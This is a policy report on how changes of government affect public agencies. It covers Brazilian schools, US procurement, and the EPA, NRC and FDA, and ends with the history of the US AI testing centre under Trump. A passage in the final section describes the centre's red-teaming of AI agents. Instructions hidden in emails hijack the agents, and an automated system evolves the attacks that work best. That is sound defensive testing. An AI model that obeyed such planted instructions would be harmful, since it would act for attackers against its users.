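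Brazilian mayors have a lot of control over municipal school staff. About 60% of headmasters are political appointees, and around a third of teachers work on contracts without job security. Akhtari and colleagues found that a change in the mayor's party in the 2008 and 2012 elections raised the replacement rate within a year by 28 percentage points for headmasters and 11 points for teachers.

Pupils' test scores in those schools were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower a year after the election, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the national distribution to about the 47th or 48th percentile. Successful education reforms such as smaller classes typically raise scores by 0.17 to 0.28 standard deviations, so a change of mayor lowered these pupils' scores by roughly a third of what such a reform would add.

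In local schools that the mayor does not control, which are run by the state or by private owners, a change of party at the town hall affected neither staff turnover nor test scores. Pupils in those schools lived in the same towns, so a local recession or a rise in crime is an unlikely explanation. Akhtari and colleagues also ruled out a shortage of money, because towns with a new party temporarily spent a larger share of their budgets on education. Whether the winning party was on the left or the right made no difference.

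The new headmasters had less experience and the new teachers had less education, but this did not fully explain the fall in scores. Staff in the affected schools also reported less training, fewer teachers' meetings and less collaboration. So part of the damage probably came from breaking up teams that had learned to work together, which could happen even if a new government chose well-qualified replacements.

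Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the Brazilian findings with only minor computational differences, and they mostly held when he changed the statistical assumptions. He then applied the same method to Chile and found no effect on test scores. He concludes that political turnover has "weakly negative effects on service quality". The Chilean result is compatible with the Brazilian one, but it suggests that the harm depends on how a country runs its schools and won't follow every change of party.

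### Procurement officers under the other party

Brazilian schools suffered when new leaders replaced staff. Spenkuch and colleagues studied officials who stay but work for a president they probably did not vote for. These were procurement officers, the career officials who manage the US government's contracts with private suppliers. Their results are fairly easy to measure because each contract has an agreed price and a final cost.

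The study compares the same officer under different presidents. A Democratic officer is aligned with the White House under Barack Obama and misaligned under Donald Trump, and the reverse is true for a Republican officer. A careless officer is presumably careless under both presidents, so the comparison removes permanent differences in ability between officers.

Misaligned officers' contracts had cost overruns about 8% larger than the average overrun. Spenkuch and colleagues attribute this mainly to morale. Officers who don't share the leadership's goals seem to put a little less effort into the job.

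An agency can therefore keep everyone and still do slightly worse work for four years. The loss is small and probably temporary, because the next change of president reverses it, whereas training a replacement for an expert may take a decade. A government that dismissed every official of the other party to cut cost overruns by 8% would probably lose much more in experience.

### How far do schools and contracts tell us about regulators?

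In Brazil's municipal schools, political turnover extended to teachers. In a US regulator, it normally stops at the top layer, and the inspectors and engineers stay. So before 2025, a typical US regulator was more like the Brazilian schools that the mayor did not control, where a change of party had no measurable effect. The staff losses of 2025 made US regulators more like the municipal schools, but Brazilian mayors filled the posts with new people, while US agencies left most of theirs empty. Empty posts avoid the disruption that newcomers bring, but they leave fewer people to do the work.

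Procurement officers are a better match for a regulator's staff. They are career professionals who apply technical rules to private companies, and they keep their jobs through a handover. But people who join a regulator often care a great deal about its mission, so a leader who opposes that mission may hurt their morale more than a change of president hurts a contracts manager's. Inspectors who distrust the new leadership might instead become more careful, because they expect to have to defend every finding. No study cited here shows which effect is stronger.

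Schools and contracts also produce a measurable result every year, whereas an inspector's mistake over a relief valve may stay hidden for ten years. Studies of regulators therefore tend to use indirect measures, such as the colleagues' ratings in the vacancy studies. A regulator could measure the quality of its work more directly by having an independent expert re-examine a sample of safety cases from before and after a handover, without telling the expert which are which.

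The average effects in these studies could also understate the danger for a regulator. One weak teacher in a large town barely changes the average score, and pupils get another teacher the next year. A nuclear or financial regulator may rely on two people for a judgement that the whole industry depends on. At the departure rate of 10.2% a year, the regulator has about a one in eight chance of losing both within four years, and its staff figures may still look healthy if it does.

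## Have respected regulators kept their norms under leaders who wanted change?

Leaders have set out to change how three respected American regulators work, with different results. At the EPA, enforcement fell sharply in the early 1980s and recovered within about three years. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, dropped several of its open procedures in 2025 and had brought some of them back by the end of 2026. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, is still changing. Its leaders are writing the changes into formal rules, which will take a later government a long time to undo.

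One agency's history can show what happens to norms, which staff counts and test scores mostly don't measure. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of a new leader as well as the close elections in Brazil do.

### The EPA, 1981 to 1985

EPA staff expected the agency to pursue companies that broke pollution laws and to keep its distance from them. Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 promising less regulation, and he chose Anne Gorsuch to run the agency. She cut its budget by about a fifth in less than two years, and enforcement fell faster. The EPA sends its serious civil cases to the Department of Justice, which takes the polluters to court. By its own count, the agency sent roughly 210 cases in fiscal year 1980 and about 110 in 1982, although the main pollution laws were still in force.

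Golden (2000), in *What Motivates Bureaucrats*, asks readers to imagine being senior EPA officials who have spent their careers enforcing environmental laws when a president who wants change arrives. They could leave, obey, wait for the next election or take their complaints elsewhere. Most EPA staff carried on with their jobs, but some passed information to congressional committees and reporters. Congress was already investigating how the EPA managed Superfund, its programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites, and how close the agency was to company executives. In December 1982 the House of Representatives held EPA administrator Anne Gorsuch in contempt for withholding Superfund documents. She resigned in March 1983, and many of her appointees left too.

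Wood (1988), in *Principals, Bureaucrats, and Responsiveness in Clean Air Enforcements*, estimated how far the Reagan presidency changed the EPA's clean air work, including its inspections. Using data from 1977 to 1985, he estimated whether events such as a new appointment or a budget cut shifted the level of this work beyond its normal ups and downs. Enforcement weakened for a while. But Wood concluded that elected leaders have limited influence over an agency with substantial resources and staff who are keen to use them. Such an agency can even move its enforcement in the opposite direction from what its leaders want.

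That conclusion is compatible with court cases falling by nearly half. An inspector can visit a factory without asking the administrator, but a lawsuit needs approval from senior officials, who can withhold it. Staff who want to keep enforcing the law therefore have more control over inspections than over court cases.

Reagan replaced Gorsuch with William Ruckelshaus, who had become the EPA's first administrator in 1970. Reagan wanted him to raise morale and repair the reputation of the agency and the administration, according to *Inside Bill Ruckelshaus' FBI file* (Bogardus and Bravender, 2025). At the televised swearing-in on 18 May 1983, Reagan promised Ruckelshaus "total support" in enforcing the environmental laws (EPA, *Charting a New Course*, 1983).

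The next day Ruckelshaus (1983), in *Fishbowl Memo*, told all employees that the EPA would deal with everyone "from the environmentalists to those we regulate" as openly as possible. He later described how this worked in *Pruitt is turning his back on transparency at the EPA* (Bangor Daily News, 2017). The agency published his full schedule and released written communications daily, and any reporter who covered the EPA could come to his regular lunches. Staff could still talk to companies, as a regulator must to understand them, but secret favours became much riskier. The number of cases the EPA sent to the Department of Justice rose to about 250 in 1984 and 275 in 1985, well above the 1980 level.

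Several things made this recovery possible, and because they happened together, it is unclear which mattered most. Gorsuch had lasted less than two years, so many people who knew how to build a case were still there. The laws had not changed. Congress had made the old course too politically damaging for the president, who then publicly backed the new one. Ruckelshaus already knew the agency, so he did not need a year to learn what it did. The staff's enthusiasm alone would probably not have been enough, because the number of court cases stayed low for as long as the leadership opposed them.

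The fishbowl memo became a custom. According to First Amendment Coalition's *EPA alerts employees to transparency principles*, every administrator from 1983 to 2001 issued one, but Stephen Johnson, who served under George W. Bush, did not. The custom later resumed, and in March Zeldin (2026) cited the 1983 original and renewed the commitment in *Message to EPA Employees from Administrator Zeldin*. The memo's survival shows that administrators still find it useful to promise openness, but they don't necessarily keep that promise. Ruckelshaus wrote his 2017 article because he thought one of them, Scott Pruitt, was breaking it.

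### The NRC's written norms

Congress set up the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1975 because people worried that its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, was too focused on promoting the nuclear industry to regulate it properly. The NRC's norms are easier to identify than most because the commission wrote them down. In January 1991 it announced five *Principles of Good Regulation*: independence, openness, efficiency, clarity and reliability. Wellock (2017), the NRC's historian, says they became part of the agency's culture. Under the principles, final decisions must rest on unbiased assessments of all the information, "with reasons explicitly stated", so an inspector should be able to look up why the NRC once accepted an unusual relief valve.

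The NRC's principles were partly a response to political pressure. In a presentation also called *Principles of Good Regulation* (2016), Wellock linked independence and openness to the regulators of the 1960s and 1970s, and efficiency and clarity to the deregulation drive of the 1980s. Both leaders who want faster licensing and the NRC's critics can therefore appeal to the principles. The present dispute is largely about how much independence and openness to give up for efficiency.

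Congress pushed for change first, rewriting part of the NRC's mission in the ADVANCE Act of 2024. The change let the agency also consider the harm from building too few reactors and burning more fossil fuel instead (Kaufman, 2025, *Resignation of a top US nuclear regulator seen as an attack*). On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order requiring a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations. The order gave the commission nine months to propose new rules and 18 months to finish them, according to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

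### Who left the NRC

In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat who had chaired the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Critics called this an illegal test of presidential power, a year before the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*. In July Annie Caputo, a Republican whom Trump had first nominated and Biden had reappointed, announced that she would leave for family reasons with a year of her term remaining. Mark Nelson, a nuclear consultant, told Kaufman that she had apparently resigned to avoid being compromised by attacks on the NRC's independence. The day before her announcement, the Senate had confirmed David Wright as chair by 50 votes to 39. In 2020 it had approved his uncontroversial nomination to the commission without a recorded vote.

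The NRC has lost many of the staff who are hardest to replace. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that "very senior, most experienced folks" had left and that interns and fellows would replace them, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more posts.

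### What the NRC changed in 2026

The staff who remained did what the order asked and wrote new rules quickly. Four of them bear on the agency's norms.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | A new licensing route for advanced reactors omits the duty to keep public radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" | General radiation standards still apply |
| 22 October | Applicants may reuse test data from reactors that the energy and defence departments have tried out | The NRC must still review each application independently |
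| 3 November | Contested licensing hearings get deadlines of 6, 12 or 18 months | The standards for a licence stay the same |
| 17 November | The NRC's outside safety committee reviews only what the law requires | The committee must have at least seven members |

The phrase about radiation doses expresses a long-standing norm that a plant should reduce people's exposure below the legal limit where it reasonably can. The draft rule included this duty, but the final rule requires only a programme to control and monitor releases. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, reported that the NRC considered its general radiation standards sufficient. The president also ordered the NRC to reconsider those standards, so the practical effect of dropping the duty depends on what happens to them.

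A contested hearing is a trial-like procedure in which opponents can challenge a licence. The NRC said these hearings often took years and usually started only after staff had finished their technical review. Under the new rule, they will start as soon as practicable after the NRC accepts an opponent's objection for hearing, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). This saves time but may require opponents to argue their case before they can read the staff's conclusions. The rule also ends the requirement that NRC staff produce a file of documents for each hearing, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

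An NRC rule will narrow the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that dates from 1957. The committee will no longer routinely examine applications to renew a plant's licence or review the NRC's safety research every three years. It will also lose its right to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) puts the expected saving at about $390,000 a year. That is very little compared with what the NRC could lose, because it has just lost many senior people and an outside committee can retain knowledge that the staff no longer have. The committee's chair, Greg Halnon, described the rule as consistent with its mission. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

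The NRC kept some older practices throughout, including publishing its proposals, inviting comments and sometimes changing the proposals in response. It dropped a plan to limit who could represent opponents at hearings, and another to make opponents argue the substance of an objection before the NRC had agreed to hear it. After receiving nearly 140 submissions about the reuse of test data, it added a clause confirming the existing safety standards.

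Few licensing decisions are available to judge. In October 2026 the NRC's final environmental review supported a licence for a uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky. The NRC extended its review of another, at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to June 2027. The extension suggests that reviews can still run long despite the pressure for speed, though a shortage of reviewers could also explain it.

### Were the old nuclear norms too slow?

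There is a good case that the NRC's norms were too cautious. Kaufman describes hearings that many people consider unnecessary and that can cost a developer more than $500,000. If slow licensing keeps coal and gas plants running, then caution about reactors causes deaths from air pollution, and the NRC's older mission gave it little reason to count those deaths. Congress reached this view before Trump returned to office. Some of the 2026 changes also began before his order. A rule exempting many routine decisions from a full environmental review took effect in April 2026, but the NRC had proposed it in July 2024, according to National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions*.

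Some supporters of nuclear power nevertheless defend the slow procedures. Nelson argues that a thorough NRC decision protects a project from lawsuits whose delays could end it. Emmet Penney of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, fears that investors will stay away if the rules swing back and forth with each government.

Speed is a better argument for changing the hearings than for losing staff. A deadline can cut delays that don't improve safety. But engineers who know reactor designs make reviews both faster and better, so if the NRC loses them, it may miss its new deadlines or meet them by checking less.

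### How reputation gave the FDA power

The FDA has far less money than the industry it regulates. Carpenter (2010), in *Reputation and Power*, argues that the agency's power has come mainly from its reputation for competence and vigilance. The law lets the FDA keep a drug off the market, but its reputation helps explain why companies, doctors and politicians accept its decisions. A company that attacks the FDA risks looking careless about safety, and a politician who weakens it may be blamed for the next harmful drug. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette (*Peering into gearworks of FDA*, 2010) that people believe the agency has kept them safe and generally "gets it right".

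Reputation also restricts the agency. If a drug harms people, everyone can see that the FDA approved it, whereas patients who die waiting for a good drug are much harder to identify. Officials who protect their agency's reputation therefore have a reason to be cautious. *Drug Kingpin*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, praises Carpenter's history but finds it less useful for explaining why regulators act as they do.

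If Carpenter is right, a leader who discards the FDA's visible habits should meet resistance from outside the agency, because companies and patients rely on those habits. Three of them came under pressure after January 2025. The first was having career scientists judge the evidence on a drug without political direction. The second was often taking disputed applications to an advisory committee, a public panel of outside experts. The third was trying to decide by agreed deadlines, which the FDA has done since 1992 in return for fees from drug companies.

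### Layoffs and ten centre heads

On 27 March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced cuts of roughly 18% to the FDA's workforce. BioCentury's *FDA hit by massive cuts* (2025) reports that the acting commissioner, Sara Brenner, had planned them with a small group that left out the directors of the centres, the FDA divisions that review products. About 3,500 people left, including the whole communications team. In April the health department also dismissed most of the staff who knew how to run advisory committee meetings.

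The jobs of the FDA's senior reviewers became very unstable. By the 2024 election, Peter Marks had run the biologics centre, which covers vaccines and gene therapies, for nine years, and Patrizia Cavazzoni had run the drug centre for almost four. Between January 2025 and May 2026, at least ten people held the two posts, according to BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship*. Richard Pazdur, a cancer specialist with 26 years at the FDA, led the drug centre for less than a month and left in December 2025. He told Lawrence (2026), in *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*, that politics had broken through the wall that used to protect scientific decisions.

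The leaders who had driven many of these changes soon left as well. Vinay Prasad, who ran the biologics centre for most of the period, departed in April 2026 during an investigation into his conduct at work. The commissioner, Marty Makary, resigned in May. CBS News' *Controversial FDA official leaving drug center post in latest departure at agency* cites a source who said that others in the administration had forced Makary to approve flavoured e-cigarettes against his wishes. If that account is correct, political pressure affected a decision that the FDA should have made on the evidence, and Makary, the president's own appointee, objected.

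Two new centre heads, Michael Davis and Karim Mikhail, took over in the spring and later became permanent. The White House withdrew its nominee for commissioner in November, however, and on 30 November Kennedy announced that Brenner would return as acting commissioner (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*). Brenner planned the 2025 cuts and will now oversee the attempt to repair the damage.

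That repair has been slow. The FDA had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). BioSpace reported that by the end of September the drug centre had gained a net ten employees, while the biologics centre had lost 36. An FDA spokesperson called morale strong, but an employee told STAT News that it was at an all-time low. The law firm newsletter *FDA In Flux* (Mintz, 2026) predicts that the loss of experienced career officials will keep causing problems, but describes the medical devices centre as steady under its existing director, so the disruption was uneven across the agency.

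### Did reviews slow down?

Current and former officials predicted in March 2025 that the cuts would slow reviews, but the FDA's own figures do not show much of a slowdown by 30 September 2025. The agency's usual review goal is to act on 90% of applications within a set time. According to its *Performance Report to Congress*, it met all ten of its review goals for applications received in fiscal year 2024 and was on course to meet eight of ten for 2025.

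The FDA missed each of the two goals because of a single late decision. It decided six of seven applications on time (86%) in one category and five of six (83%) in the other. The median time to approve a drug stayed at about eight months for priority applications and 12 months for standard ones. The FDA often missed its targets for arranging meetings with companies, but it had missed them before the cuts too.

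These results are preliminary. By that date the FDA had decided only four of the 30 standard applications for entirely new drugs, so most of the difficult reviews were still going on. RBC Capital Markets found that the FDA missed 11% of its deadlines in the third quarter of 2025, compared with an average of 4% before, according to *FDA drug delays rise in Q3* in Becker's Hospital Review. Silverman and Pham (2026), in *It's About Time*, found that the FDA met nearly all its deadlines for novel products in 2025. Both findings can be true, since a handful of late decisions is enough to move the quarterly figure. The FDA approved 46 new drugs that year, slightly below the recent average of about 50, according to *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025*. In October 2026, analysts at the bank Jefferies had the impression that decisions were generally on time.

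Speed is also a poor measure of care. In earlier work summarised in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, Carpenter and colleagues found that once the FDA had deadlines, approvals bunched just before them, and that this bunching was associated with more safety problems after the drugs went on sale. Reviewers with too little time may meet the deadline but miss problems.

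### Public panels and disputed drugs

The clearest change was that the FDA consulted outside experts less often. Lawrence reported that the agency held 14 advisory committee meetings in 2025, down from 38 in 2024. Nicole Verdun, who led the review of cell and gene therapies, scheduled a meeting on Capricor's treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. Prasad cancelled the meeting and later fired her. Another company, Sydnexis, said it had spent millions preparing for a September meeting before the FDA cancelled it. The agency rejected both products.

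FDA officials defended the change, arguing that the panels are slow and expensive and that some members have financial ties to the companies involved. The new leaders weakened a norm that had begun to decline under their predecessors, long before 2025. About half of new drugs went before a committee in 2010, but only 6% did in 2021, according to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*.

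The FDA also disagreed with its advisers more often in 2025. It went against three of seven panels (43%), compared with 16% between 2020 and 2024 (McKenzie 2026, *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*). This is weak evidence of a real change, because at the old rate, three or more disagreements out of seven would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

The substitutes for the panels were sometimes worse than private decisions. In March 2026 the administration arranged a press call in which a senior FDA official, speaking anonymously, criticised an experimental treatment for Huntington's disease. The company had no public forum to answer in, and outsiders could not question the official's analysis. Makary and Prasad also announced policies through journal articles and social media, whereas the FDA normally publishes a draft and asks for comments.

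The FDA brought back panels and draft policies in 2026. In July a panel voted nine to three that Capricor had not provided substantial evidence that its treatment worked, BioWorld reported. The FDA then rejected the treatment again. Because outside experts had this time examined the data in public and mostly agreed with the FDA, the public had far better grounds for trusting the decision than in 2025. Their review also makes it harder to accept the explanation of Capricor's chief executive, who believes that the agency took a dislike to the product under Prasad.

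The FDA reversed other decisions. In August 2026 it approved a flu vaccine from Moderna, whose application Prasad had refused to accept in February, and a melanoma treatment from Replimune that it had rejected twice. These approvals may mean that the new leaders are easier to persuade, though investors welcomed them as a return to normal. FDA briefing documents published in July suggested that Replimune's statistical method had inflated its results, so the treatment's approval is not proof of a better review.

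Three officials told Lawrence that the White House now has to approve new committee members, a job that career staff used to do. This change may outlast the people who made it. A future panel could meet in public and follow the old timetable but still contain only people who already agree with the administration.

### People, practices and decisions compared

| Agency | People | Practices | Decisions |
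|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, 1981–85 | Leaders left after a scandal; enough experienced staff stayed | Openness became an explicit rule in 1983 | Court cases fell by nearly half, then passed their old level |
| NRC, 2025–26 | Staff fell by about 15%, including senior experts | Written principles remain; hearings and outside review are shrinking | Too few to judge |
| FDA, 2025–26 | About 3,500 left; at least ten people ran two centres | Public panels lapsed, then partly returned | Mostly on time; several reversals |

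The EPA and the FDA recovered some of their norms after outsiders turned against the agencies' leaders. At the EPA, the opposition came mainly from Congress. At the FDA, drug companies, investors and patient groups all complained that they could no longer predict what the agency would do. This fits Carpenter's theory, since these groups had come to depend on an FDA that behaved consistently. But Makary apparently lost his job over e-cigarettes, and Prasad left during an inquiry into his conduct, so the older procedures may have come back mainly because their successors happened to prefer them.

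The NRC is less likely to be rescued in a similar way. Congress, the president and much of the industry want faster licensing. The NRC's leaders have also made their changes in ways that are harder to reverse. Ruckelshaus needed only a memo and the president's support to reverse much of what Gorsuch had done, but a future NRC chair will need a majority of the commission and a new round of public comments to restore a rule. The same procedure limits the current leaders, who had to give up some of their proposals.

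There is firm evidence for the departures at all three agencies, the fall and recovery in EPA enforcement, the NRC's new rules and the decline in FDA panels. The general slowdown predicted at the FDA had mostly not happened by late 2025, though jobs there are still hard to fill. Critics expect the NRC's safety reviews to weaken, while the commission expects quicker decisions with no loss of safety. Neither forecast has been tested yet. The NRC's hearing rule covers only cases that open from 3 December 2026, so a complex case could run until the middle of 2028. A reactor licensed under that rule would then take years to build, and another president will have taken office before anyone can judge how safely it runs.

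## What happened to the US AI centre after the change of president?

The US AI centre kept testing models after the president changed in January 2025, and by May 2026 it had agreements with more developers than it had under Biden. Then, under the same president, it lost two directors in three months, stopped publishing its findings and began to answer partly to White House officials. It was less protected than the EPA, the NRC or the FDA because it was less than three years old and no statute set out its duties or gave it power over companies.

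### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The institute became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. In August 2024 it announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. Late that year, the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of two new models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

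The centre's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from Biden's White House staff. She left in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump's inauguration, which is normal for someone so close to the outgoing president.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but also said the centre would make sure that AI systems stayed secure. NIST (2025) described CAISI as the industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. It also confirmed that CAISI would stay inside NIST, so the staff kept their employer and their colleagues in neighbouring laboratories.

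NIST itself was short of permanent leaders. It had an acting director in June 2025, and a slide on its other leadership changes listed seven officials, six of them acting. Its next confirmed director, Arvind Raman, took office on 30 June 2026, according to NIST.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration asked NIST and the centre for better methods of measuring models, up-to-date tests for national security risks, and tests of whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions. It also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. To carry out the plan, the new leaders needed people who could test models, which probably helped the centre to survive.

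### What was still running in March 2026

On 27 March 2026, fourteen months after the inauguration, NIST (2026) presented its AI work to its outside advisory committee. The slides show that the centre had kept much of its testing programme. Under agreements with frontier developers, its staff could use models before and after release and share results with the developers in confidence. The developers also waived their terms of service so that testers could try to get round a model's safeguards.

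The centre also chaired a taskforce on national security risks, set up in Biden's last months. Its members included the energy, defence and homeland security departments, the National Institutes of Health, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence and protects government systems. More than 290 outside organisations worked with the centre through a consortium.

One method that survived is the centre's way of testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, such as sorting email. An attacker can hide an instruction in an email, and the agent may follow it as if it came from the user. To study this hijacking, the centre built a copy of Google's office software, used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files, and attacked agents working in it. It published its first results in January 2025, the month of the inauguration.

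By March 2026 the centre had automated the attacks. Its system generates many of them, keeps developing the ones that work best, and measures how much effort it takes to break into each model. A fixed set of attacks tends to make a model look safer than it is, because real attackers adapt. The centre also released improved test code for anyone to use. This preserves some of the centre's knowledge outside the government, but not the experience testers use to decide what to try next.

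The purpose of the work had changed more than the technique. The centre now used the automated attacks to show how much more vulnerable Chinese models were than American ones. Its five areas of focus were adoption of AI at home, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment and protection against adversaries. Safety was not among them, although the centre still tested models for dangerous chemical and biological capabilities.

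NIST wrote these slides about its own work and arranged them to match the Action Plan, so they are better evidence of what was under way than of how well it was going. In them, NIST also asked the committee how it could recruit talented AI researchers faster, which suggests a staffing problem.

### Two directors gone in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) says he was reportedly pushed out after four days. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that this happened after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in a dispute with the administration. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the Pentagon had declared the company a risk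 to the military supply chain.

The Commerce Department's account is different. It told Mitchell that it had decided to move in another direction, and her sources said that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department picked someone else. The two accounts differ on whether he had really started the job, but not necessarily on why he lost it, because the department did not explain its decision. The centre lost a leader who had seen from the inside how two of the companies it tests build their models.

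His replacement, Chris Fall, had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and was advising the deputy commerce secretary, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). On 5 May, soon after his appointment, the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the administration's priorities, so five developers were now cooperating.

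Fall's resignation became public on 20 July. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* reports that a Commerce official said his appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department did not say so in April, when its spokesman announced Fall as the centre's "next Director" and praised his scientific leadership. If the department did plan a short appointment, developers and staff who relied on the announcement had no way of knowing.

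Raman became acting director of the centre three weeks after he took charge of NIST. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but there was still none in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Raman is an engineer and former university dean, so he has some qualifications for the job, but he also has to run NIST, a large national laboratory. His temporary role has no legal deadline.

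### The June executive order

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June gave other agencies the lead in judging the most capable models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good a model is at cyberattack and defence. The NSA's director sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may then offer the government early access to that model under a voluntary arrangement.

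The order never mentions the centre. The three lead agencies must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, when they design the process, but the NSA's director need not consult Commerce about the threshold. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, compared the order with a draft from May and found that, after that draft, the White House added the commerce secretary to the consultations and cut the maximum period of early access from 90 days to 30.

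The NSA and CISA already tested models with the centre on a taskforce that the centre chaired, so the order mainly changed which agency was in charge. There was a reasonable case for this, because the NSA has far more experience of cyberattacks than the centre, a small unit of a standards laboratory. The centre's testers could also pass on what they know, so the government need not lose their knowledge. But once the work is classified, staff need security clearances to see it, and universities and companies without cleared staff cannot check the methods.

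The benchmarking process covers only cyber capabilities. The order did not give the centre's testing for chemical and biological risks to anyone else, so that work may have stayed with the centre.

### How the centre stopped publishing

The first sign of a more secretive approach came in May. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department removed the details from its website within a week of announcing the three new agreements. The link later led to the centre's own site.

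On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises that article and names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the report and said that many agencies were contributing to the president's agenda. The centre was expected to continue testing models internally.

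Republican senator Ted Budd objected within three weeks. In a letter dated 26 June, he asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported a larger role for the NSA but thought it should work with the centre. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that American companies need to know about security flaws in Chinese models before they use them. He addressed the letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and sent only a copy to Lutnick, whose department runs the centre. The Associated Press dates Congress's questions about the missing reports to August, but Budd had asked two months earlier.

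The pause outlasted its stated reason, at least formally. The order's 60-day deadline passed on 1 August, and the Associated Press found in November that the centre was still not publishing its research. "Research" may cover more than the model reports the Journal described. Nobody has published the instruction, so outsiders cannot tell whether it also covers the centre's guidelines for people who run their own tests.

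Secrecy is sometimes justified, since a detailed report on how a model helped to break into a power company's network could teach an attacker to do the same. The Journal linked the instruction to fears about cyberattacks and biological weapons. But a regulator can usually leave out the dangerous details and still publish its main conclusion. Published accounts don't describe the pause as limited to such details, and it seems to have stopped even reports that embarrassed nobody in Washington.

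### The evaluations before and after

| Published evaluation | When | Whose models | Did the centre need the company's help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the British institute | November 2024 | American | Yes, for access before release |
| o1, with the British institute | December 2024 | American | Yes, for access before release |
| DeepSeek's models | September 2025 | Chinese | No, the models were open |
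| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Chinese | No, if the model was open like its predecessors |

Under Biden, the institute published tests of new American models that the public was about to use. Budd's letter cites two evaluations from Trump's term, both of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The centre's public work continued after the change of president, but its main subject changed, as the Action Plan had asked.

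It is hard to tell from the later reports whether the centre had a norm of publishing unwelcome findings. The first DeepSeek evaluation reported "shortcomings and risks" in its title, which suited an administration that wanted companies to buy American. Publishing a warning that an American model was dangerous, a week before its release, would have been a harder case. The Biden-era reports came closer to that, although the developers had agreed to the tests and the institute had no power to delay a launch.

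Under both administrations, the centre published only a small part of its work. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's announcement as reported in Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers could see what the models were capable of. The few reports the centre published let outside experts look for mistakes in its methods, but those experts have had no new reports to examine since the pause.

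### A third name and a White House task force

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Executive Order 14434). Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order doesn't change any statute and that, for now, the two terms mean the same thing. By the next day, NIST had retitled its main AI page. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

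Staff don't lose knowledge when the centre is renamed, but its old work becomes harder to find. Someone who wants the centre's early tests in 2029 will have to search for three names and two terms. The order does not require agencies to rewrite historical documents, so the old reports can at least stay as they were.

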